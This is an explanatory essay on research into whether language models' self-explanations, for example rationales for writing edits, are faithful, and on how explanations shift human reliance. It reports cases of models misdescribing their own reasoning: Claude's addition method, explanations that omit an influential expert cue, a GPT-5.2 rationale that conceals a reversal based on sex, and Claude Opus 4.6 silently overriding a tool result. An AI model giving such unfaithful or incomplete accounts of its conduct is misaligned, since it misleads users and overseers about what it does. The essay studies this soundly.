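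Models sometimes answer the same question differently on different runs, and no explanation could make that predictable, so a gain of 37% does not imply that the other 63% of the explanation is false. Mayne and colleagues estimated that a predictor who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would reach a gain of 78%, compared with the 36% they measured. For Gemma 3 27B, the two figures were 91% and 35%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100% in both models.

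### Whether the model knows something that others do not

A good explanation could help a predictor just by pointing out what matters in the case. High blood sugar, for example, is relevant to diabetes whichever model makes the diagnosis. To check for this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

| Family of the model being predicted | Gain with its own explanation | Gain with another model's explanation |
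|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The model's own explanation was better every time, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Having a reasoning trace may explain part of the advantage, but the Gemma models, which do not write one, had the advantage too. Measuring a model's internal states is a more direct way to look for such knowledge.

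A model's own explanation has a real but small advantage over another model's, which gave predictors between 88% and 95% of the benefit, depending on the model family. Most of what helped the predictors was therefore information about the case and the answer, which another capable model could have supplied. If the same is true of rewrites, a tool that has a second model write its rationales, as Preply does for grammar, would lose little predictive value.

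### Explanations that mislead every predictor

Explanations improve predictions on average, but some mislead badly. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong prediction. This happened in 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

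In one of the pedestrian dilemmas, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and explained that since the numbers were equal it would "follow the principle of not taking active measures". The researchers then swapped the men and the women. Under that principle the car should still have continued, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve, which again killed the four men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

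The explanation in this example left out the sex of the victims, but the data as a whole do not show models hiding their social biases in particular. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common if the counterfactual changed the person's education or occupation, and no more common if it changed their race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mainly have trouble describing how they use the features most relevant to the task.

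Rationales for edits often cite general principles, such as "avoid unnecessary hedging" or "prefer the active voice". Such a principle gives the reader a firm expectation about the next edit, which is useful if the model follows the principle and harmful if it doesn't. At a rate of 7%, a writer who used rationales to predict forty edits would be badly misled on about three. The rate for edits may differ, though, since it varies widely even between models doing the same task.

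### When people make the predictions

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test, this time with 28 people as the predictors. The participants saw a yes-or-no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. Then they saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer and predicted again. The follow-up might differ from the original question by only one word. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" was followed by the same question about a sports car.

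After people saw the explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions out of 700. By Mayne and colleagues' formula, the gain is only 0.05. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. In a study this small, the two-point gain in accuracy could be chance, and some of the extra confidence may have come from considering the question a second time. Even so, the explanations seem to have raised confidence considerably while barely improving accuracy.

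The participants also wrote down how they reached their predictions. An explanation helped most when it stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question. One person read that a US programme gives free or cheap school lunches to eligible students, and inferred that GPT-4 would answer that few students were guaranteed a lunch. Other explanations contained convincing details that did not determine GPT-4's next answer. One participant noticed a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would answer that police officers were in danger. Hong and Roth use this case to show how an explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

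Explanations improved models' predictions far more than people's. On the wider set of questions, they improved a weaker model's predictions by about 30 points and a stronger model's by about 15. On the questions people also answered, a model's prediction agreed with the human one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The gains that Mayne and colleagues measured with model predictors may therefore be weak evidence of how much a human reader would benefit.

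The form of the explanation also matters. In a second paper, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted their answers to other questions about the same passages. Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer improved exact predictions by 18 to 24 points, compared with 3 to 4 points for a short explanation written after the answer.

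Hong and Roth also identified the sentence in the passage that most influenced each answer, by altering the passage and observing the effect. Quoting that sentence in a fixed template improved predictions by 10 to 17 points, much more than the model's own short explanation did. But when they had another model turn the same evidence into a smoother, easier-to-read sentence, the improvement fell to about 2 points.

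This seems to be bad news for tooltips, which are usually short and often post-hoc, but the result may depend on the task. In Hong and Roth's first study, models predicted slightly better with post-hoc explanations than with step-by-step reasoning. Much of the reasoning's benefit also came from its account of the passage, since one model's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and predictions of the other models' answers by an average of 18.

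### Asking the model for the counterfactual

A tester can also ask the model to write the counterfactual itself, changing the input as little as possible so that its answer will change. The tester then submits the new version as a fresh question. If the answer changes as intended, the model has correctly identified something its answer depends on.

In *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025) asked seven open models to revise inputs from six datasets so that the models' own answers would change. In one example, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model solved a word problem about the weight of a box of sweets, then had to revise the problem so that its answer would become 25. The correct answer to its revised problem was 22, and the model answered 26. On these school maths problems, most models wrote a version that led them to the intended answer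 less than 10% of the time. They succeeded far more often on tasks that involved classifying the sentiment of texts or making simple decisions about people, though results differed widely between models.

The success rate on the maths problems rose sharply when the earlier conversation remained in the model's context. The revised problem was the same in both cases, so the model's answer must have depended on the earlier messages, which included the target number. A rationale could also wrongly pass a test because of earlier messages if the tester ran the test in the chat that produced the edit.

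More recent results are somewhat better for large models. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026), ten models classified film reviews as positive or negative and judged whether one sentence followed from another. The models then altered the texts to try to reverse their own judgements. The share of alterations that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

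Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models first name the evidence for their answer, then change only that evidence. These changes were smaller and overlapped more with the words people had marked as important, but they reversed the models' answers less often. Naming the evidence first made the changes look more sensible to people but a poorer guide to what the model does. A tool that writes the rationale before the edit could have the same problem.

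### Running the test on an edit

All of these results come from classification and question answering. Mayne and colleagues describe extending their measure to free text as an open problem. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025) adapted the general approach to news summaries and medical suggestions, and found that explanations helped observers more with the summaries. Summaries are closer to rewrites than medical suggestions are, but the explanation of a summary covers a whole text, while a rationale for an edit usually concerns one change.

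The procedure itself carries over easily. Suppose an assistant receives this sentence:

> The budget was approved by the committee at its March meeting.

It changes the sentence to "The committee approved the budget at its March meeting", and the rationale is "Removed the passive".

Before running the test, the tester writes down what the rationale implies, so that they can't later fit the rationale to whatever happens. If the model edited a sentence because it was passive, it should rewrite passive sentences more often than active sentences that are otherwise alike, and its rewrites should make the passive sentences active.

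Next, the tester needs matched sentences. The obvious pairs are misleading, because a passive with "by" is two words longer than its active version. A model that only wanted shorter sentences would appear to object to the passive. Leaving out the committee solves this, since "The budget was approved" is shorter than "The committee approved the budget". The tester can then vary voice and length separately:

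| Length | Passive | Active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 words | "The budget was approved." | "Members approved the budget." |
| 11 words | "The budget was approved by the committee at its March meeting." | "The committee approved the budget at its meeting in early March." |

One such set is not enough, because the model may react to the word "budget" or to some other incidental detail of the wording. The tester would want several dozen sets on different subjects, preferably adapted from real drafts, and would submit each sentence in a new conversation with the same instruction that produced the original edit.

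The tester also needs to run each sentence many times. Herrewijnen and colleagues object to many existing tests of this type because a model can respond differently to identical inputs, and because a change as small as a missing comma can alter its output. To measure that noise, the tester could include pairs that differ only in a comma or a space. If the model's output varies as much within those pairs as it does between active and passive sentences, the test has found no effect of voice beyond noise. Herrewijnen and colleagues also warn that asking for an explanation can change what a model does, so the tester should include that request in the test if the product uses it.

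The share of sentences that the model rewrites will then point to one cause or another. These invented figures show three clear-cut patterns:

| Sentence | If voice matters | If length matters | If the model rewrites everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short passive | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Long passive | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Short active | 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Long active | 20% | 80% | 80% |

Only the first pattern supports "Removed the passive" as a reason. In the second, the model was shortening the sentence, and switching to the active voice was one way to do it. In the third, the model changes almost anything it receives, perhaps because users who ask for edits expect to see some, and the rationale only describes this edit. Real results would be messier. The tester would also have to read the rewrites, because a model might shorten the long passive sentence by cutting "at its March meeting"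 and leave the passive in place.

In the last step, an observer, ideally a person who uses such tools, sees the original edit and a new sentence, and predicts whether and how the model will rewrite the new sentence. The observer then reads the rationale and predicts again, and the tester calculates how much the prediction improved.

A diagnosis such as "heart disease" reveals very little about how the model reached it, but an edit shows exactly which words the model changed. Someone who sees a passive sentence become active may well guess, without reading the rationale, that the model tends to make passive sentences active. A perfectly faithful rationale could then have a gain near zero, because it repeats what the observer had already worked out. So the gain shows whether the rationale adds information to the edit, and the rewriting rates show whether the rationale is true of the model.

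For the drug sentence, the gain could be negative. Take these two sentences, each with eight words, like the original:

> The drug also reduces deaths among older patients.
>
> The tax may reduce deaths among older drivers.

If the model deleted "may" for concision, it should delete "also" from the first sentence about as often. If it tends to state findings about drugs as settled, it should keep "also", and it should keep "may" in the sentence about the tax. An observer who had seen only the original edit might expect the model to remove more hedges. After reading the rationale "More concise and direct", the same observer might start to expect it to cut any spare word. If the model then removes hedges and little else, the rationale has made the observer's predictions worse. A fall in accuracy from 80% to 74% would be a gain of −0.30.

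The test works less well for vague rationales than for specific ones such as "Removed the passive", which are much easier to refute. "More concise and direct" fits so many edits that it rules out very little, so a low score could mean either that the rationale is false or that it predicts nothing in particular.

A rationale can also be right about one edit without describing a general habit. The model may have made the budget sentence active only because the previous sentence was about the committee. It would then show no preference for the active voice on isolated sentences, and the tester would wrongly reject a true rationale. To avoid this, the tester can keep the surrounding paragraph and change only the sentence in question, or change the previous sentence and check whether the model still makes the edit.

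## What measurements inside the model show about rationales

Changing a model's input shows which parts of the input affect the output, but not how the model produces that output. Researchers with full access to a model can study this process directly by recording and altering its activations, the long lists of numbers that make up its internal state at each word it processes. They can then compare the results with the model's own account of what it did.

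### How a Claude model adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two pathways at once. One estimated that the sum was near 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it got the answer. The response described a process in which it added the ones, "carried the 1" and added the tens. The trace of that conversation contained the same two pathways as before, not this schoolbook method. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned the method it actually uses by training on the answers themselves.

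The researchers trace a computation by training a substitute for part of the model, made of 30 million components called features. Each feature is active on only some inputs, which often have something recognisable in common, such as a number ending in 6. The researchers run the substitute on a prompt, calculate how strongly each active feature promotes or inhibits the others and the answer, and discard the weak links, which leaves a diagram of probable steps. The diagram describes the substitute, so they check it by suppressing or swapping features in the real model. For example, Claude completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with Austin. When the researchers swapped its Texas features for California ones, it answered Sacramento.

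The feature for adding 6 and 9 also helps the model predict the year in certain journal citations. In a similar test, researchers replaced it with a feature for adding 9 and 9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. The addition example is a single case from a model released in 2024, so it shows that a model can misdescribe its own method, but not that models usually do.

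Carrying the one is a good reason to believe that the answer is 95, but the model didn't use that method. A style rule attached to an edit can likewise be plausible but unfaithful to how the model chose the edit. The mismatch is harmless in this sum, because every correct method gives 95, but with edits it can mislead the reader about what the model will change next.

### Whether an explanation draws on the original computation

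A post-hoc explanation comes from a new computation, which may or may not use whatever led to the answer. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, tested whether it does. Four models answered multiple-choice questions that began with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. This raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points in three of the models. When asked why they had chosen it, three of the four models gave the expert as the reason in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4%.

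This resembles the hint experiments, but Eftekharizadeh also took measurements inside the model. A transcript alone can't show whether the expert's opinion played no part in the explanation or influenced it without being mentioned.

In the most promising case, Eftekharizadeh found a pattern in the model's state that tracked which option the expert had named, with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect). Altering the state along that pattern changed the words the model was likely to use in its explanation more than altering it along a comparable random pattern did. This does not prove that the explanation used the cue, because a meaningless pattern, fitted to scrambled labels, still produced 61% to 76% of the effect. The fourth model passed one of the tests, though the alterations being compared were not the same size. Eftekharizadeh concludes that the link is "not established"; it may still exist.

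Even with full access to a model, it is hard to show that an explanation is based on the real cause of an answer. Showing this is easier if the researchers supply the internal state themselves.

### Planting a concept in the model's state

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) did this with a method called concept injection. Lindsey chose 50 words at random, recorded a model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about" each word, and subtracted the average for other words. The result was a list of numbers representing the concept. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added those numbers to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

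To succeed, the model had to say that it noticed an injected thought, name the right concept and stay coherent. It also had to report the injection before writing the concept's name, because otherwise it could have inferred the injection from its own output. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time at the best injection strength and location. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to notice one. In one failed trial, the injected concept was "ocean", and the model denied noticing anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

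These experiments verify very little of what the model writes. Lindsey knew which concept was present and could therefore check whether the model had detected something and named it correctly. The models often added details, such as that a thought felt "overly intense", which Lindsey warns may be made up.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a rationale. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and then asked about it. The model replied that the word was an accident. But when Lindsey had also injected the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, the model accepted the word as its own choice. So this model drew on its earlier internal state, as well as the text, to judge whether it had meant to write something. A truthful rationale such as "I cut 'may' because..." would need that kind of access, although in this experiment the model only had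 to accept or disown a word, not explain it.

Other researchers doubt that these results amount to much self-knowledge. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on large open models. The models could detect that something was wrong without reliably identifying it, and tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which an unusual prompt pushed the model towards a concept and nobody touched its activations. Four open models often mistook these for injections, even after instructions to tell the two apart. They may have been noticing that something was unusual, wherever it came from. (Singh and colleagues could not run the test on the Claude models that Lindsey used.)

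A model's state can also contain information that its answer leaves out. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters gave the same answer every time it was asked whether anything had changed inside it. Its stated confidence was lower when the researchers had intervened, so some information about the change reached its output, but not the part a user would read as the answer.

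### Training models to explain themselves

If models explain themselves poorly by default, training might help. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, began by giving GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini preferences that the models could not have guessed. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one type of decision, such as choosing between two flats. The options always differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight w between −100 and +100. The character preferred the option with the higher score:

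> score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃ + w₄a₄ + w₅a₅

Here a₁ to a₅ are the option's values for the attributes, put on a common scale. The researchers trained the models on 50 choices per character and never showed them the weights. They then asked each model, in a separate conversation, how heavily it weighed each attribute.

| What the model reported on | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences from the training | 0.54 | 0.50 |
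| The same, after practice at reporting | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Preferences it already had | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| The same, after practice at reporting | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The figures are correlations between the weights the models reported and the ones they used, where 1 is a perfect match. Before the training on choices, the models' reports barely correlated with the new weights, so common sense does not explain the results. Practice at reporting also improved the models' accounts of preferences that the researchers had not given them.

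Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights each model used from its choices, not from measurements inside the model. The training might also have taught the models to describe their new preferences while teaching them to act on them, with no self-examination involved. The researchers leave that question open. All the decisions were between two options with five numerical attributes, and an editor's trade-off between brevity, caution and rhythm is much harder to put in that form.

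Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, checked explanations against internal measurements. In one task, they took a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of the model's activations with those from the same prompt about Rome. A trained copy of the model had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. In another task, the copy had to predict how the model would answer a multiple-choice question if a hint were removed from the prompt. The researchers checked those predictions by running the model without the hint, which doesn't require looking inside it.

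| Who explained the Qwen model | Swapped activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, without training | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| A Llama model, with training | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| The same model, with training | 64.0% | 83.4% |

These are the shares of explanations that were exactly right. Training accounted for most of the difference, but a model trained to explain itself also did better than another model given the same training. This advantage may come partly from the similarity between the model explaining and the model being explained. In a third task, describing what a Llama model's features respond to, a close relative of that model did about as well as the model itself.

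The hint task most resembles explaining an edit. A company could run its assistant with and without the instruction to shorten sentences, record which edits disappear without it, and train the assistant to predict them. The rationale "I cut 'may' because you asked for shorter sentences" could then be checked against that record. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) takes a similar approach, and counts an explanation as faithful if it mentions a change to the prompt when, and only when, that change altered the decision. Nobody in these studies trained a model on rewrites, and Li and colleagues advise checking such explanations by other means when the stakes are high.

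Accurate reports don't prove that a model is examining itself. Singh and colleagues reanalysed two sets of experiments in which models had seemed to read their own states, and found that simple programs given only the input performed as well as the models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes evidence that models have special access to themselves. It also cites a finding that models guess the randomness setting for their own output no better than they guess other models' settings. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) therefore calls for internal evidence that a report and the behaviour it describes share a cause.

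### Turning an internal state into text

Researchers can also skip the model's own account and translate its state into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to do this. The first receives the activations at one word, h, and describes them in English. The second sees only the description and tries to rebuild the original numbers, giving ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making the squared distance between h and ĥ small. The researchers score the result as

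> variance explained = 1 − (average error of ĥ) / (average error of always guessing the mean state)

A perfect copy would score 1, and their versions reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Descriptions of a model's internal state can expose things that the model leaves out of its reply. In one test, researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 do a sum with a calculator tool that they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and relied on that answer, and tracing supported this interpretation. Someone who read only the reply would have assumed that the number came from the tool.

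Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions also contain false claims about the text the model had just read, and they advise trusting the general themes more than the details. Training rewards a description only for helping to rebuild the numbers, not for being true. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the training so that a description has to capture a range of possible states, which limited the growth of such false claims.

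Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured how much this matters by having the second copy of the model score how well each description matched a state. The model preferred the right description to descriptions of other states in all 320 comparisons. In a test of 35 cases where the alternative was a fluent version of the same description with one false claim, it preferred the right one only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The false claims were all about the conversation, and none were about the model's reasoning. If the same weakness applies to claims about reasoning, a description of the drug edit might well show that the model was dealing with a medical claim, but not whether it cut "may" for brevity or because it treated the claim as settled.

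Editing a description of a model's state can show whether the description has any connection with what the model does next. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took a description of Claude's state between two lines of a poem, when it was about to rhyme with "rabbit", and changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout. They rebuilt the state from each version and added the difference between the two to the model's activations. The poem changed to match about half the time.

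Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tried this on a small Qwen model as it solved maths problems. Such models often stop to check their work, starting a paragraph with something like "Wait". Vitenko took descriptions of the model's state at the end of a paragraph and rewrote the part that predicted what would come next, so that it predicted either doubt or a continuation of the solution. Vitenko then converted the original and edited descriptions back into numbers and put the difference between them into the model once, only at that point. As a control, Vitenko used a random list of numbers of the same size.

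| Added to the model's state | Doubt next, at ordinary points | Doubt next, at points just before "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random numbers | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit pushed the model in the direction of its wording, and the random numbers did not have the same effect. The words therefore correspond to something that can change the model's behaviour, but this doesn't show that the original descriptions were true. Both replacement texts were fixed templates, and Vitenko did not test whether the rest of the description was needed. Here too, the descriptions contained invented details, including a sentence the model had never written, and they explained only 30.4% of the variance in the model's state during reasoning.

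### The causes of one rewrite

To find out why a writing assistant removed "may" from the drug sentence, a researcher with full access to the model could examine its internal state just after "The drug", where it wrote "reduces" but could have written "may". If the assistant wrote a reasoning trace first, it may have made the decision there. Tracing might show that features for brevity, or for established medical findings, made "reduces" more likely, and the researcher could test that by suppressing those features. A description of the internal state at the same point might suggest causes the researcher had not thought of. Both methods could fail on this sentence, and a writer using a commercial product can't try either.

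Success would probably turn up several causes. In the Dallas example, Claude reached Austin by way of Texas, but a more direct association between Dallas and Austin also contributed. An edit is likely to be at least as mixed. As an illustration with invented numbers, let the chance that the model deletes "may" be

> p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = −1 + 1 + 1.5 + 0.5

The −1 stands for a slight tendency to leave the sentence alone. The other numbers stand for the writer's request for shorter sentences (1), a habit of stating drug findings as fact (1.5), and a confident sentence just before this one (0.5).

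| What the researcher removes | Chance that the model deletes "may" |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 88% |
| The request for shorter sentences | 73% |
| The habit with drug findings | 62% |
| The confident sentence before | 82% |
| All three | 27% |

The deletion remains likely without any one of these causes, so none of them is the only reason. There is also no single correct way to divide the credit among them. Removing the causes one at a time lowers the chance of deletion by 15, 26 and 6 points, a total of 47, but removing all three together lowers it by 61. A real model would have many more causes, and they would combine in less simple ways.

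Tracing the model's computation could also show that it has a habit with drug findings, but not where the habit came from. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, descriptions of its internal state suggested that it represented the user as a Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had to search the training data for the source, and there they found translated questions paired with untranslated answers.

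A one-sentence rationale can't list all this, and leaving most of it out isn't a fault. In an example from Lindsey and colleagues, Claude read about a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and other symptoms, and had to choose one more symptom to ask about. It chose disturbed vision and explained that the case suggested preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The trace showed that the model also considered other conditions and gave the symptoms different weights. When the researchers suppressed the features for preeclampsia, the model's first choice changed to a question about appetite. The rationale omitted much of this, but it named a cause that affected the choice and that a doctor could assess.

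A cause of a rewrite matters to the user if knowing it would change what they do with this edit or expect of the next one. The writer of the drug sentence already knows about the request for shorter sentences, so a rationale that cites it may be true but give them no new information. If they learned of the habit with drug findings, they would go back and check every other medical claim in the draft. Someone cutting a notice to fit a word limit might care only about the length.

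A rationale can meet this standard by giving only the true cause that sounds best. "I made this shorter, as you asked" would pass because the deletion would become less likely if the researcher removed the request. But it would omit the habit with drug findings, which had a larger effect.

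## How explanations change which suggestions people accept

A rationale might help a writer notice a bad edit, or it might just make them more willing to accept any edit. To tell these effects apart, a study needs to measure the acceptance rates for correct and wrong edits separately.

Most experiments that report both rates use questions with right and wrong answers, not edits. People see a model's answer, with or without an explanation, and decide whether to accept it.

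### Two acceptance rates

Let H be the share of correct outputs that people accept, and F the share of wrong outputs they accept. F directly measures overreliance. The letters stand for "hits" and "false alarms" in signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell signal from noise.

The theory assumes that each suggestion gives the reader some impression of how sound it is. Sound suggestions make a better impression on average, but impressions vary and the two groups overlap. The reader accepts every suggestion that makes a good enough impression. If the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, two formulas give the distance between the curves and the position of the reader's threshold:

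> d′ = z(H) − z(F)
>
> c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into standard deviations, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Discrimination, d′, is 0 when the reader accepts wrong outputs as often as correct ones, and negative when they accept wrong ones more often. The reader's general leaning, c, is negative if they tend to accept outputs and positive if they tend to reject them.

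The students of Tao and colleagues who only chose which suggestions to adopt had an H of 81% and an F of 65%. Since z(81%) is 0.878 and z(65%) is 0.385,

> d′ = 0.878 − 0.385 = 0.49
>
> c = −½ (0.878 + 0.385) = −0.63

These students could tell the suggestions apart slightly and had a strong tendency to accept them. For the students who also had to justify their decisions, d′ was 1.31 and c was −0.43.

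The difference H − F is a simpler measure of discrimination, and it was 16 points for the first group. It usually agrees with d′. But if rationales raised both rates by 14 points, as imagined earlier, the difference would stay the same while d′ would rise to 0.84, because the students would wrongly reject only 5% of sound suggestions instead of 19%. Whether they had become better at telling sound suggestions from unsound ones would then depend on the measure, so a conclusion is safest when both measures support it.

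The values of d′ and c below are calculated from each study's published rates, which pool all participants' decisions. Pooling tends to understate d′ when some people accept suggestions more readily than others, so the values are better for comparing conditions within a study than for comparing studies.

### Explanations and sources for factual answers

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, showed 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional chatbot. Half of the answers were wrong, though the participants didn't know the proportion. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both, or neither. GPT-4o wrote the explanations. When an answer was wrong, the researchers still asked GPT-4o why that answer was correct, much as a model given Tiptap's sample prompt has to explain why a change improves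 the text.

| What came with the answer | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Two of the d′ values are negative because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. On these questions, the wrong answer often sounds more likely than the right one. The differences between the rows are more informative than the values themselves.

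Explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect answers. When the answers came without sources, adding explanations raised acceptance of correct answers (H) by 11 points and of incorrect answers (F) by 4.6, so people got slightly better at telling them apart. When the answers already had sources, explanations raised H by 6.5 points and F by 8.7, and people got slightly worse at it.

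Part of the increase may have come from participants distrusting answers that had no explanation, since 28 of them wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer for that reason. Explanations also made people less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. After a wrong answer without sources, 65% of participants wanted to ask one when the answer had no explanation, compared with 28% when it had an explanation.

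Sources on their own raised H by about 6 points and lowered F by 10, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. People accepted 63% of the wrong answers when they clicked on a link, compared with 76% when they had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so those who did may simply have been more careful. The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate, and fabricated references like the one in Tao and colleagues' experiment could have the opposite effect.

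Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, or about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, so the difference may have come from the questions. But if contradictions do help readers notice errors, bad edits will be harder to catch when a model writes more consistent rationales for them.

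### Arguments for and against an answer

An explanation can also include the case against the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* by asking high-school graduates to judge a model's answers to eight problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough science to follow an explanation, but most could not have solved the problems. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgment.

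The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the model's full reasoning trace, a summary of it, an explanation of why the answer was correct, or a two-sided explanation with up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 words on why it might not.

| What came with the answer | H | F | d′ | c | Accuracy | False trust |
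|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 60.4% | 40.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 | 56.2% | 43.6% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only the two-sided explanation genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't support this. They define false trust as

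> false trust = wrong answers accepted / all answers accepted

and by that definition it was highest when people saw no explanation at all. They attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge, but they had assigned people to the conditions at random, so the other groups should have been just as limited. The two-sided explanation also tied with the full trace on accuracy, and the trace had a slightly higher d′.

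Palod and colleagues also say that the two-sided explanation was the only format with which people both accepted more correct answers and rejected more wrong ones than they did without an explanation. By the same figures, the summary and the trace also did both, though the trace lowered F by only 0.2 points.

The worry about one-sided explanations still has some basis. People who read them accepted 58.0% of wrong answers, compared with 54.2% for people who read no explanation. False trust fell anyway, because acceptance of correct answers rose much more. A company that reported only the fall in false trust would omit that its users accepted more wrong answers.

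The two-sided explanation differs from the others in c, the leaning to accept. People who read it accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as people who saw no explanation, but more of the answers they accepted were right. People who read the trace told right answers from wrong about as well, but were more inclined to accept answers overall. This is a reasonable but tentative argument for two-sided explanations where accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm. Each condition had only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so chance could easily account for a seven-point difference in F, and for the advantage of the other explanations over none.

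Writing the case against an answer is harder when the answer is right. In the researchers' example, the model had correctly solved an integral, and the reasons for doubt were mistakes that somebody might have made but the model had not, such as mishandling a substitution or getting a sign wrong. A two-sided rationale for the drug sentence would have real points to report on each side, but for a corrected typo the model would have to invent an objection.

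The invented doubts in a two-sided explanation may mislead people who would otherwise have judged well. Participants who had said they immediately knew the answer judged the model correctly 80.0% of the time when they saw only its answer, and 61.5% of the time with a two-sided explanation. Those groups were small, so the drop is only weak evidence of this effect.

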